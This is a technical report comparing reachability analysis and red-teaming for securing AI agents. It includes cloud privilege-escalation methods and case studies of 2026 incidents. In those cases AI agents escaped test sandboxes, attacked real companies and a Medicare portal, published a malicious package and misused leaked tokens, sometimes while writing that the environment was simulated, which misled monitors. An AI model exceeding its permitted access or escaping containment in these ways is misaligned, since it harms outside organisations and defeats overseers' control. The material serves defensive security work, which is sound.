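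Only the first link really needed a tester, and testers know how to find this flaw. *AWS Customer Security Incidents*, a public index, lists reports of SSRF flaws that exposed AWS credentials, or could have, at Mozilla, Evernote and HelloSign. Attackers can also search for such openings at scale. When a jury convicted Thompson in 2022, the US Department of Justice said she had built a tool to scan AWS accounts for misconfigurations and had downloaded data from more than 30 organisations. Hands-on testing therefore doesn't have to be slow if the team already knows which flaw to look for.

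In November 2019 AWS released a stricter version of the metadata service. It requires a program to obtain a session token before asking for credentials, which many SSRF flaws don't let an attacker do. Static tools can now also check a server's configuration to see whether it still accepts requests without a token. Datadog now flags servers that are open to the internet, use the older version and have a known SSRF flaw. The configuration shows the first two conditions, but finding the SSRF flaw requires examining the application.

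The US bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, fined Capital One $80 million in 2020. The regulator said in its order that the bank's internal auditors had failed to identify numerous weaknesses in the bank's cloud systems. One query would not necessarily have prevented the breach, because a large bank has many roles with more access than they need, and somebody has to decide which findings to act on first. If a tester had obtained the firewall's credentials, Capital One would have had a strong reason to start with the firewall's role.

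The helpdesk agent could have the same flaw, because it can send web requests to any host. Suppose its harness runs on an ordinary cloud server that still uses the older metadata service. A customer could write a ticket asking the agent to open the metadata service's address and include the result in its reply. If the agent complied, the customer would have the server's credentials. If the server runs under the helpdesk role, the customer could then send requests as that role, bypassing the limits the engineers built into the harness. The reach set already allows for this inside the cloud account, but the shop's red team would have to write such a ticket and try it to find out whether it can get the credentials out.

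## Which recent agent incidents would each method have caught?

AI agents have a much shorter record than cloud accounts, but published reports describe four incidents from 2026, and one weakness in a service for running agents, in enough detail to judge what each method would have found beforehand. The companies involved seldom make this judgment, so the verdicts below are inferences from the routes they describe, apart from some statements by Anthropic about its own tests.

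### A simulation connected to the internet

Before AI developers release a new language model, they test how well it can attack computer systems. Irregular, an outside firm, builds simulated company networks for these tests. The tests are usually capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine and retrieve a piece of secret text, the "flag". Anthropic told its Claude models in the prompts that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but machines in Irregular's environment could connect to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

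In July, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, which involved six of the runs. In August it found a fourth, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed.

| Language model | What it reached |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company whose domain matched the fictional target's name, including credentials and a database with several hundred rows of production data |
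| Claude Mythos 5 | The public Python package index, where it published a malicious package. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and credentials from one of them opened a security company's database |
| An internal research model | One company's internet-facing application, after a scan of about 9,000 targets |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Systems of outside organisations, after it failed to abort its task |

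OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models also exploited a real website from within Irregular's environment. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers normally check fictional company names against real ones but missed this little-known domain. Models from several of Irregular's customers then attacked the site.

The open connection was part of the network's configuration, so a reachability analysis could have found it before any agent ran. Anthropic wrote in July that careful validation of all internet access paths would have helped to expose the problem sooner. Its advice to outside testers, in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), now includes a rule that a solver could check almost as written. By default, a test environment may connect to nothing outside except the language model's own API, the interface through which programs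 send it requests:

```
for every machine m in the test environment and every address a:
    if m can open a connection to a, then a is the model's API
```

Almost any internet address would have broken this rule here. The check has to include the machines the agent is supposed to break into. According to Anthropic, the misconfiguration gave internet access to machines that Claude accessed during the tests, so analyzing only the agent's starting machine might have missed some routes.

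Someone would also have had to write down the rule on internet access. Irregular sometimes allows controlled access on purpose, because real attackers use the internet, so an open connection isn't always a mistake in its environments. Neither company knew this connection was open. With an explicit rule, they would have discovered their misunderstanding as soon as one of them ran the check.

A much simpler test would have worked too, since one successful web request from inside the environment proves that the connection is open. Static analysis becomes more useful after the repair, when engineers want to show that no machine can contact any outside address, which a few refused requests can't establish.

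Closing the connection also makes it harmless for a fictional domain name to match a real one. Irregular points out that people keep registering new domains, so a fictional name can become real after the engineers have checked it. The check is then out of date even though nobody has changed the test environment.

#### Why thousands of attack exercises didn't reveal it

The incidents happened during exercises in which agents were already carrying out attacks. Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations before a release. It says incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. At exactly one in 10,000, a team that ran 3,000 simulations would have had a 26% chance of seeing at least one incident. The rate was presumably higher in the few scenarios that could go wrong, but nobody knew which those were.

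Someone also had to notice the incidents, and Anthropic didn't find any of them until July, though the earliest dates from January. The two affected organisations it managed to contact had noticed nothing. Irregular explains that the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity anyway, so ordinary monitoring tools flag most of what the agent is supposed to do.

A red team that instead told its agent to find a way out of the environment would almost certainly have found the open connection. Anthropic now asks its partners to have the language model attempt an escape before the real tests, under close human supervision. Ideally they do this inside a second sealed environment, so that an agent that escapes the first still can't reach the internet.

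The damage also depended on what the models did once they were online. In its later alignment assessment, Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world and could not be solved within the exercise's limits. When Anthropic built one, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%.

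At those rates, two runs would have been enough for a 96% chance of seeing the problem in Mythos 5, and nine runs for the newer models. The behaviour was common in this situation, but the situation was rare, and the red team would have had difficulty thinking of it. Anthropic is cautious about applying the newer models' results to the real world. Those models acted only after writing that their environment was simulated, which was true in the replication.

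#### What the models wrote about the internet

Anthropic changed its view of the cause. In July, it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models kept writing that the internet they saw was simulated. It later said it should have avoided such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they wrote.

To test the explanation, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the transcript and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the targets were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, which had recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, attacked much less often after Anthropic added signs that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal research model stopped after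 it concluded that its target was real, but in most reruns it carried on.

A sentence in a prompt is therefore a poor substitute for closing the connection. The transcripts also show that a red team could misjudge its results if it relied on the agent's explanation. Anthropic tried new monitors that look for sabotage and reckless behaviour in a model's written reasoning. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A log of outgoing connections would show where the requests went, whatever the agent wrote about them.

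### An isolated environment with an unknown flaw

Anthropic started its search because of an incident at OpenAI. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a zero-day vulnerability, a previously unreported flaw. The models then accessed the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) adds that the models got into customer environments on other AI infrastructure services, and that OpenAI later found more affected organisations than it had first reported.

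A check of the network settings would probably have passed this environment. Anthropic describes it as a sealed sandbox, a closed-off space for running untrusted programs, and the models needed a software flaw to get out. The check's result would have been true of the formal model but not of the real system, because the formal model is built on the assumption that the isolation software works.

Static analysis could still have shown what the agent could reach if the sandbox failed. Engineers can remove the sandbox from the formal model and run the analysis again. If the result includes the whole internet, only one piece of software keeps the agent out of everyone else's systems, and a second barrier is justified. The helpdesk agent's reach set is already calculated as if the harness were not a barrier.

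Red-teaming had a better chance of finding the flaw itself, and in a sense it did, since the models found it during a cybersecurity test. A red-team exercise aimed at the sandbox, with the same models, could plausibly have found it first. An exercise with older or weaker models might have found nothing, which would have been little evidence of what a more capable model could do. The exercise would also have been dangerous without a second barrier, because a successful escape would have put the agent on the internet.

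Anthropic now has unreleased models try to break out of its own virtualisation software, which keeps virtual machines separate. It also searched recent internal tests for escapes. In the tests run inside its sandbox tools, it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a break-in elsewhere. A configuration check might have found these misconfigurations.

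### Internet access that the testers wanted

In a test that began on 25 July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. The prompt listed the simulated networks the agents could attack and several systems they had to leave alone, but it didn't specify what they could use the internet for.

AISI identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the test's limits. OpenAI's account covers the two that involved its GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, the agent used a GitHub access token that another company's agent had left in public view, and registered accounts with outside network services. In the other, it made a server in its test environment reachable from the internet. The server held attack code meant for the simulated network. The setup didn't work, and there is no evidence that any outside system contacted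 the server.

A reachability analysis would have shown that the agents could contact the internet, which AISI already knew. It couldn't have found a violation, because AISI had set no limit on outside connections. A list of approved download sites would have given the analysis a rule to check, but the list would probably have included GitHub, which hosts many security tools. A stricter gateway that allowed downloads but refused logins and new accounts would have blocked more of what GPT-5.6 Sol did.

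No snapshot would have contained the token either. Another agent had left it on a public site, so it wasn't in AISI's test configuration or any policy the testers controlled. An agent's reach can grow because of what another agent leaves behind, and an analyst who examines one agent at a time won't anticipate this.

A short trial would probably have exposed the behaviour, because the real test exposed it within days. On 28 July AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and staff contained the activity within roughly an hour. The Irregular incidents went unnoticed for months. AISI's agents misbehaved more visibly, and its monitoring responded to outgoing traffic, where an unexpected transfer is easier to notice than one more attack in a log full of them.

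### The Medicare portal

In June an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that OpenAI's research team had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, describes it as an internal agent without the usual safeguards. The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

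The agent then found a way to run instructions on the Medicare statistics server through its public reporting interface, without an account or password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials.

An analysis of OpenAI's own configuration would have shown very little of this route. The agent needed the internet for its research, so the analysis would have listed the portal among the many millions of sites the agent could contact. Getting into the portal depended on a flaw in somebody else's server. MulVAL, which traces attacks through a company's network, can account for software flaws, but only those that a scan has already found, and nobody has a list of such flaws for the whole internet.

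The helpdesk agent's reach set has the same weakness. Its entry "any host on the internet" includes every badly protected server. If the shop's engineers read that entry as "can send a web request", they will underestimate what the agent can reach. They should assume that the agent could get into some of those servers and that the shop might have to explain why it did.

Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, could have found the flaw by testing its own server. Its security staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September with the help of penetration testers, people who attack systems to find weaknesses. By then OpenAI had told them roughly where to look, which made the flaw much easier to find. A competent earlier test would still have had a fair chance of finding it, because the flaw was open to anyone who could use the public interface. A check of access policies would probably have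 missed it, since the agent never needed an account's permissions.

A red team could have tested for the behaviour on OpenAI's side by setting up an imitation statistics site, putting the required figures behind a weak barrier and asking the agent to find them. The agent would pass if it reported that the figures aren't public. A standard prompt injection test would have missed the problem, because nobody had planted any instructions and the agent went too far in trying to complete an ordinary research task.

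How often it would have done so is unknown. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs, so the behaviour may be rare in ordinary research. But it may be common when only a weak barrier protects the data an agent needs, as with Mythos 5 in Anthropic's replication. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for unauthorised access to Australian government websites, in the plural, which suggests that the Medicare portal was not an isolated case.

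### Credentials inside AgentCore

The last case is a weakness that security researchers described, with no reported victim. BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* examines Amazon's AgentCore service, which runs each agent or tool in its own small virtual machine. A metadata service inside that machine supplies credentials for the agent's execution role, the AWS role it acts under. Ordinary AWS servers have a very similar arrangement, which played a part in the Capital One breach.

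BeyondTrust, a security company, found that a principal with one particular AWS permission can read the credentials of any AgentCore execution role. An attacker with those credentials can send requests directly to AWS without having to persuade the agent to do anything, so the language model's training and the guardrails around it can't stop those requests.

All the facts that make up this route are in the account's configuration. The policies show who has the permission, and the settings show which role each agent runs under. An analyst needs one more rule, which closely resembles the one for the shop's reporting function:

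```
actAs(Q)  if  actAs(P) and P has the permission over agent A
              and A runs under Q
```

A static tool with this rule can find every principal in the account that could take the route. A tool without the rule reports that the execution role is unreachable, as PMapper does for the AgentCore path that uses PassRole. A general rule about assigning roles wouldn't cover BeyondTrust's route, which takes credentials from roles that AgentCore already uses.

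How much the attacker gains depends on the execution role. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, shows that AgentCore's starter toolkit creates this role automatically. A developer who uses the toolkit may never have read the role's policy. Before anyone deploys the agent, a static analysis can list what the role permits.

Red-teaming would have found the route only if the team attacked the cloud account as well as the agent. A team that only wrote hostile prompts and read the agent's replies would have missed it, because the attack doesn't go through the language model. A cloud tester who knew how AWS servers provide credentials would have had good reason to look for the same arrangement in AgentCore.

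### The cases side by side

| Case | What an attacker or agent could reach | Static analysis beforehand | Realistic red-teaming beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular's test environment | Real companies' systems and data | Yes, given a rule that the environment must have no internet access | Yes, if the aim was to get out. Ordinary test runs very rarely showed it |
| OpenAI's isolated environment | Hugging Face and other outside services | Probably not, though it could have shown what depended on the sandbox | Possibly, with an equally capable language model |
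| AISI's test with internet access | Outside accounts and services, and another agent's token | Only the access that AISI had chosen to allow | Yes, probably within days |
| Medicare statistics portal | Non-public files on a government server | No | Probably, in a test of the portal. Possibly, in a test of the agent |
| AgentCore credentials | Whatever the agent's role may access | Yes, once the tool has the rule | Yes, in a test of the cloud account. No, in a test of prompts alone |

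These verdicts benefit from hindsight. Writing the right query or building the right imitation website is easy after reading how an agent got in. Before the incidents, engineers would have had to pick these checks from a long list, and some of the "yes" entries would probably have been misses.

The table also can't show how often either method succeeds. When an engineer finds an open connection and closes it, nobody publishes a report, and red teams' findings often stay private too. Published incidents are mostly cases that got past whatever checks the organisation had, so they are better evidence of what organisations failed to check than of what a method can find.

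Disclosure depends heavily on a few companies' decisions to search their records. Services Australia learned of its breach from an OpenAI email in September, almost three months after it happened. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first reports under a disclosure framework that OpenAI had just introduced. A month later, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) described two further incidents that OpenAI rated critical and had discovered or disclosed only months after they occurred.

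Most companies that use agents don't have transcript archives like these. Coker quotes Ax Sharma of Manifold Security, who argues that if OpenAI couldn't see its agent attacking an outside system at the time, other organisations should assume they would also miss such an attack without dedicated monitoring. So the small number of reports from ordinary businesses is weak evidence that their agents behave well.

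METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for review, and the search found no further cases of similar severity.

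The four incidents are also unusual because the agents were running without their normal safeguards. Three happened during hacking tests, where the task was to break into systems. A helpdesk agent is less likely to scan the internet for targets, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. It also calculates that the cyber classifiers it ships with Claude Fable 5, which screen for attacks, would have blocked the three incidents it reported in July.

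None of the four incidents began with a stranger's instructions in a ticket or a web page, which is the attack that most red-teaming of agents tries to reproduce. Red-teaming might well look more useful in a set of cases from customer service or office software, where an agent is much more likely to read a hostile message.

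## How can the two methods be combined for an agent deployment?

The helpdesk agent has access that nobody meant to give it, and strangers write to it all day. The shop's engineers can use the calculated reach set to choose what to attack, then use the results of the attacks to correct the calculation. The work forms a loop:

1. List the agent's credentials, tools and network routes, and every place where outsiders can put text that it reads.
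2. Compute the reach set, assuming that the agent may do anything its permissions allow.
3. Remove whatever the task doesn't need, and compute the reach set again.
4. Attack the running agent, starting with the reachable actions that would do the most harm.
5. Turn every surprise into a new rule or a new entry on the list.
6. Rerun the calculation whenever the configuration changes, and repeat any attacks whose results the change could affect.

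### Why the calculation comes before the attacks

Removing access usually takes less work than testing it. If 30 skilled people each spend a day trying to get the agent to take one harmful action and all fail, the shop gets an upper bound of only about 10% on the success rate. Testing five harmful actions this way would take 150 days of work. If the engineers can remove the access that two of those actions require, they save 60 of those days and get a proof that the agent can't take those two actions, instead of a 10% bound.

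Red-teaming before verification can also be dangerous. In Irregular's exercises, language models broke into real companies through an internet connection that neither Irregular nor Anthropic knew was open. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends using AI systems as red-teamers only where their out-of-scope actions couldn't harm critical systems. A reachability check before the exercise helps to establish whether this condition is met.

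A short, unguided attack at the beginning may still be useful, because the calculation omits any credential that nobody has listed, and an attacker may find one by chance. If the agent is already in use, a day of this could be worthwhile, but the full exercise should wait until the engineers have removed the unnecessary access.

After the first round, the work depends on what has changed:

| Change | Reach set | Earlier red-team results |
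|---|---|---|
| A policy or network rule | Recalculate | Still useful for actions that the change doesn't affect |
| The agent's instructions or language model | Stays the same | Out of date for every action |
| A new tool or token | Add it to the list, then recalculate | Out of date, because a new tool can change which actions the agent chooses |

The reach set survives a new language model because the calculation never assumed anything about the old one.

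### TAC, with a full or partial view of the account

Hu and Khurshid's TAC is a program that looks for privilege escalation in AWS. Its developers call it a hybrid because it can work with a complete configuration or with only part of one. Neither version attacks a running system, but the version that works with a partial configuration resembles red-teaming in that it chooses each question based on earlier answers.

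The developers first reviewed more than 14,000 AWS operations by hand, looking for those that can pass permissions from one entity (a user, group, role or service) to another. They grouped these operations into 219 templates. Each template gives the type of entity that passes the permissions on, the type that receives them, and the operations that make this possible:

```
(from: group,  to: user,  by: AddUserToGroup)
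```

The templates fall into five categories:

| How an entity gains permissions | Templates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 15 | Attaching a policy to itself |
| Delegation | 149 | Updating a stack of resources so that AWS changes a function's role |
| Inheritance | 6 | Adding a user to a group |
| Code execution | 42 | Replacing a function's code |
| Credential takeover | 7 | Creating an access key for another user |

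The helpdesk agent's original route through the reporting function belongs under code execution.

Given a complete configuration, TAC draws an arrow between two entities wherever a template lets permissions pass, and marks it as open or closed under the current settings. It spreads permissions along the open arrows until nothing changes, which is a fixed-point calculation like the one for the reach set. If the suspected entity now holds a permission that can open a closed arrow, TAC opens that arrow and spreads the permissions again.

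For example, suppose a server runs under role A, which can take on role B, and role B can read customer files. The first calculation gives the server all of role A's permissions, including permission to take on role B. Using that permission activates the arrow from role B to the server, so the second calculation gives the server permission to read the files, and TAC reports an escalation.

#### Choosing the questions

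The partial version is meant for outside auditors whose customers won't hand over their whole configuration. The customer decides which entities to reveal, under anonymous names. TAC then presents one question at a time, always of the form "does this entity hold this permission?", and the customer can answer yes, no or not at all. After each yes, TAC updates the graph and repeats the fixed-point calculation.

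In the server example, TAC's first question might be whether the server has permission to take on role B. If it does, the next question is whether role B can read the files. If it can, the route is complete. If the server lacks that permission, a question about role B would probably be wasted, and TAC's next question should be about a different route.

The larger test accounts allowed 8,448 questions, so it matters to ask them in a good order. The developers used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to train neural networks on 2,000 practice accounts. The networks lost one point for every question, which rewarded them for finding routes quickly. The developers trained a separate network for each of 27 types of starting entity, because a route that begins with a user tends to differ from one that begins with a service.

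#### Detection results

Hu and Khurshid compared both versions with three older tools that had access to the full configuration. The table gives the share of escalations each one missed.

| Test accounts | TAC, full view | TAC, partial view | PMapper | Pacu | Cloudsplaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 generated by a language model | 0% | 27% (100 questions) | 12% | 20% | 26% |
| 31 from Bishop Fox's test account | 0% | 0% (20 questions) | 29% | 32% | 39% |
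| 2 from real companies | 0% | 0% (60 questions) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The older tools' results on the 31 small accounts match those Bishop Fox reported in 2021, which makes that comparison more credible. The result for the real companies is striking but comes from only two configurations, each with a route of at least five steps.

The perfect score on the generated accounts is less impressive because the language model that wrote them drew on AWS's documentation and published escalation techniques, which also informed the templates. A technique that nobody had documented could therefore be missing from both the accounts and the templates. Datadog's catalogue of escalation paths would be a more independent test.

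The tests also don't measure false alarms. Hu and Khurshid argue that every route TAC reports is real by construction, but all 533 test accounts contained an escalation, so the tests don't show how TAC behaves on a safe account. TAC's calculation also only adds permissions, so it can produce a false route when a step removes access.

For the partial version, the choice of questions made a large difference. On the generated accounts, it missed 57% of escalations with 10 questions and 27% with 100, and its successful searches took 19 questions on average. Without the practice accounts, it missed 65% with 100 questions, and choosing questions at random missed more than 93%. The perfect score on Bishop Fox's accounts means less, because those accounts allowed only 27 questions and TAC could ask 20 of them. A simulator answered all the questions, so nobody yet knows how accurately busy engineers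 would reply.

If the partial version finds a route, the customer's answers confirm each step. If it finds nothing, a route may still exist that depends on an entity the customer didn't reveal or on information TAC didn't request. An auditor should therefore treat an empty result much like a red-team exercise that found nothing.

### Services whose permissions nobody can read

The shop can't see what the agent's token permits at the parcel carrier, so it is in the same position as an auditor. The engineers can ask the carrier the kind of questions TAC uses, such as whether the token can look up deliveries for the carrier's other clients.

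They need to treat missing answers differently, though. TAC counts a permission only after a yes, which avoids false alarms but can miss routes. To rule out access, the engineers must count every permission until they get a no:

```
mayDo(A)  if  the agent holds the token
              and the carrier offers action A
              and the carrier hasn't confirmed that the token excludes A
```

The result is an outer bound, probably a large one. With the carrier's consent, trying the token on an invented delivery can confirm some of the listed permissions, but a refusal isn't enough to rule one out.

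Asking for a narrower token is usually better than investigating a broad one. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to use short-lived credentials where possible. It also advises them to count keys, authenticated sessions and access grants in other services as part of an agent's "blast radius", the damage it could do.

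If the carrier can't issue a narrower token, the shop can move the existing token out of the agent's reach and into a small program that looks up only the parcels of the customer who wrote the ticket. The token would still be dangerous if somebody stole it from that program. If neither arrangement is possible, the shop should revoke the token and have its staff look up deliveries.

### How much of the reach set has the red team tried?

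Red teams often report how many prompts they sent and how many the agent refused, as in the Cloud Security Alliance's test plan for PyRIT. These figures can help the shop compare two versions of its agent, but they don't show whether the team tried everything that matters. For that, the team can calculate its coverage:

```
coverage = sensitive reachable actions the team tried to cause
           / all sensitive actions in the reach set
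```

Suppose the engineers remove the unnecessary access and then count five remaining sensitive actions. The helpdesk agent could still pay a false refund, make a customer a written promise that the shop won't honour, look up another customer's delivery, save a false statement in its notes, or put private text in a request to the carrier.

| How the team divides 300 attempts | Coverage | Upper bound if all attempts fail |
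|---|---|---|
| All on false refunds | 20% | 1% for refunds, nothing for the other four |
| 60 on each action | 100% | 5% for each |

Another 3,000 attempts at a refund would leave coverage at 20%. Splitting the attempts evenly across actions isn't ideal either, because a false refund does more harm than a misleading promise. The team might make a modest number of attempts at every action and spend the rest of its time on the most harmful ones.

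The definition counts what the team tried to cause, whether or not the agent did it. If the language model refuses every time, the checks behind it remain untested. The team can test those checks by sending a request straight to the tool, as if the language model had complied.

tianpan.co's *Reachability Analysis for Agent Action Spaces*, an engineer's blog post, applies coverage to sequences of tools as well as single actions. With 40 tools and four steps, there are up to 2.56 million sequences, though the agent would never produce most of them. The post recommends marking every short sequence that appears in the logs and treating the rest as "unobserved" rather than unreachable. In its opening example, a tool that revokes access keys sits unused for six months until a user remarks that a token feels old.

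The post proposes ranking untested sequences by their probability multiplied by the damage they would do. It gives no data on how well this works, and the probabilities would be hard to estimate. Ordinary logs can show how often customers trigger an action, but an attacker will target actions that customers never trigger, so damage is the better guide for red-teaming.

A coverage figure is also reliable only if the reach set is complete. If the set leaves out an action, the team can report 100% coverage without ever having tried that action.

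### Cost and access to the configuration

The calculation takes little time. TAC finished within a second for most accounts and within 40 seconds for the larger real one, which had 251 entities and 2,826 permissions. Most of the work is done by people, who have to compile the list, write rules for tools that no existing program covers, and decide which findings matter. Much of that work carries over to the next run. Red-teaming needs skilled people again whenever the agent's behaviour may have changed, although a program can replay the old attacks with little effort.

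Hu and Khurshid suggest that a company's own security team should run the full version of TAC on every proposed configuration change, and that outside auditors should use the partial version. They cite a survey in which more than 90% of organisations had concerns about sharing their cloud configuration with outsiders. The concern is reasonable, because a snapshot of an account would show an intruder how it is configured, and the credentials used to collect the snapshot would let an intruder see the same information. The shop should protect both at least as well as the customer database.

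It is harder to decide whether the red team should see the reach set. Testers who have seen it can go straight to the most harmful actions, but they may also overlook whatever the engineers overlooked. The shop could give the reach set to most of the team and have one or two people start without it, since they are more likely to try something it leaves out.

### The helpdesk agent goes through the loop

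Suppose the shop starts again from the agent's original settings. The engineers make a decision about each entry on their list:

| Entry | What it lets the agent reach | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to read tickets | Every customer's tickets | Limit it to tickets from the customer the agent is answering |
| Permission to change and run the reporting function | The customer database | Remove it |
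| Web requests to any host | Any server that accepts a request | Allow only the carrier's hosts |
| The carrier's token | Unknown | Replace it with a short-lived token for the shop's own parcels |
| The refund tool | Payments up to the limit | Keep it, with checks on each order and a cap on the total |

Removing the leftover permission closes the route to the database. The list of approved hosts stops the agent from getting the server's credentials from the metadata service or sending private text to an outside server. AWS's Reachability Analyzer can't check rules based on domain names, so the engineers also send requests to several hosts that aren't on the list and confirm that the requests fail. Those tests could still miss a host that the rules wrongly allow.

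The agent's job is to answer customers, so it can still give information to outsiders in its replies. The engineers therefore also narrow its access to tickets. The harness now takes on the helpdesk role for each ticket with temporary credentials that cover only that customer's files.

The red team then tries all five sensitive actions. While testing the notes, one tester gets a reply that mentions another customer's complaint. The tool log shows that the agent read only the tester's own tickets. The complaint came from the notes file, which the harness shares across all customers. The engineers had included the notes in their data-flow graph as a way for one ticket to influence a later session, but no rule treated them as a place where private data could collect. There were really six sensitive actions, and the team had covered only five.

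The engineers add the missing rule:

```
canReveal(X, C)  if  X is in notes that the agent reads while answering C
```

With the shared file, the rule lets any customer's details reach any other customer, so the calculation now shows the leak. The engineers give each customer a separate notes file and rerun the calculation. The result no longer shows the leak, and the red team repeats its attack to confirm that the attack now fails on the real system.

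The refund tool now checks each order against the carrier's records, but a customer can still pass that check by persuading the carrier that a delivered parcel never arrived. No access rule can separate this claim from an honest one, because the records are identical in both cases.

The shop can measure the misuse by checking a sample of paid refunds against other evidence, such as a signature on delivery, and it can limit the damage with the cap. If the tool pays at most $500 a day across all sessions, the shop can lose at most $3,500 a week, even to an attacker who has found a trick that always works. But once the day's $500 has run out, honest customers have to wait for a member of staff, and an attacker could use up the money on purpose.

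From then on, the calculation runs before every change to the agent's permissions, tools or network rules. If an engineer restores the old permission for another test, the check fails before the change takes effect. The calculation should also run every night, because people sometimes change settings directly in AWS's control panel.

### When one method might be enough

A small deployment that rarely changes may need little red-teaming. If an agent can only read a public manual and answer the person who wrote to it, its reach set contains nothing private and no harmful actions in other systems. An engineer could establish this by hand in an afternoon. The agent's answers are still worth a short test, since they could include dangerous advice, but a month of attacks would reveal little more about its access.

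Small deployments tend to grow, however. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other national cyber agencies, describes a hypothetical purchasing agent whose owner checks its permissions only at launch. Other agents gradually come to rely on it. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in its workflow then inherits the agent's broad access and can approve payments. A calculation of what the agent can reach, run after every change, would have listed that access, but someone would still have had to decide that it was too broad.

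When an agent changes, red-team results often go out of date faster than the rules used for formal verification. A new instruction or language model can affect every red-team result, while most of the rules describe AWS and stay the same. Teams that change their agent every week sometimes argue that their rules will always be out of date, whereas an attack tests whatever is running today. But a new tool usually needs only a few new rules, and until somebody writes them, the engineers can assume that the tool does anything its credentials allow.

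The argument is stronger for a prototype that holds invented data and has no route to real systems. Its owners can reasonably red-team it first and postpone the detailed analysis, provided they have checked that no such route exists.

### Government guidance in 2026

Six national cyber agencies recommended both restricting agents' access and red-teaming them several times in 2026. They advise organisations to give each agent the minimum permissions for its task, restrict it to approved tools, and regularly compare a register of agents with those running. They recommend red-teaming both during development and once the agent is in use.

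The agencies describe weaknesses in both approaches. They warn that an attacker can exploit a permission check that a system performs only once, at start-up. In one of their scenarios, an attacker compromises a component of an agent that sorts support tickets. The agent still relies on stored permission decisions, and the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies also describe gaps in today's tests of agents that can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". They advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and having a person approve high-impact actions. On that advice, the shop should probably have its staff approve at least the larger refunds.

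After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the recommendations on minimum permissions and regular red-teaming. The British advice reported by Mascellino followed in August and recommends analysing threats to an agent's prompts, tools, networks and services before deployment, and blocking network connections by default where possible. The National Cyber Security Centre called this advice interim and said formal guidance would replace it.

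In October, NIST, NSA and CISA asked organisations to limit each agent's access, map and restrict unauthorised communication channels, use a strict list of approved network destinations where possible, and red-team these controls before relying on them. They advise organisations to assume, when designing controls, that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations. Their document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they say it may also apply to companies that deploy them. It focuses on agents that overstep their limits without anyone telling them to, and its definition of a control incident excludes actions that result from prompt injection. An action caused by a malicious support ticket would therefore not count, though many of the same controls would help.

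NIST is also adapting SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, to AI. Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025) reported that the planned versions included one for single agents and one for groups of agents. The project is now called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, because a US executive order of September 2026 directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

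A careful administrator with a spreadsheet could follow the agencies' advice on access. None of the practices described here requires a computed reach set or a proof, so an organisation could follow them all and still miss a route like the one through the reporting function.
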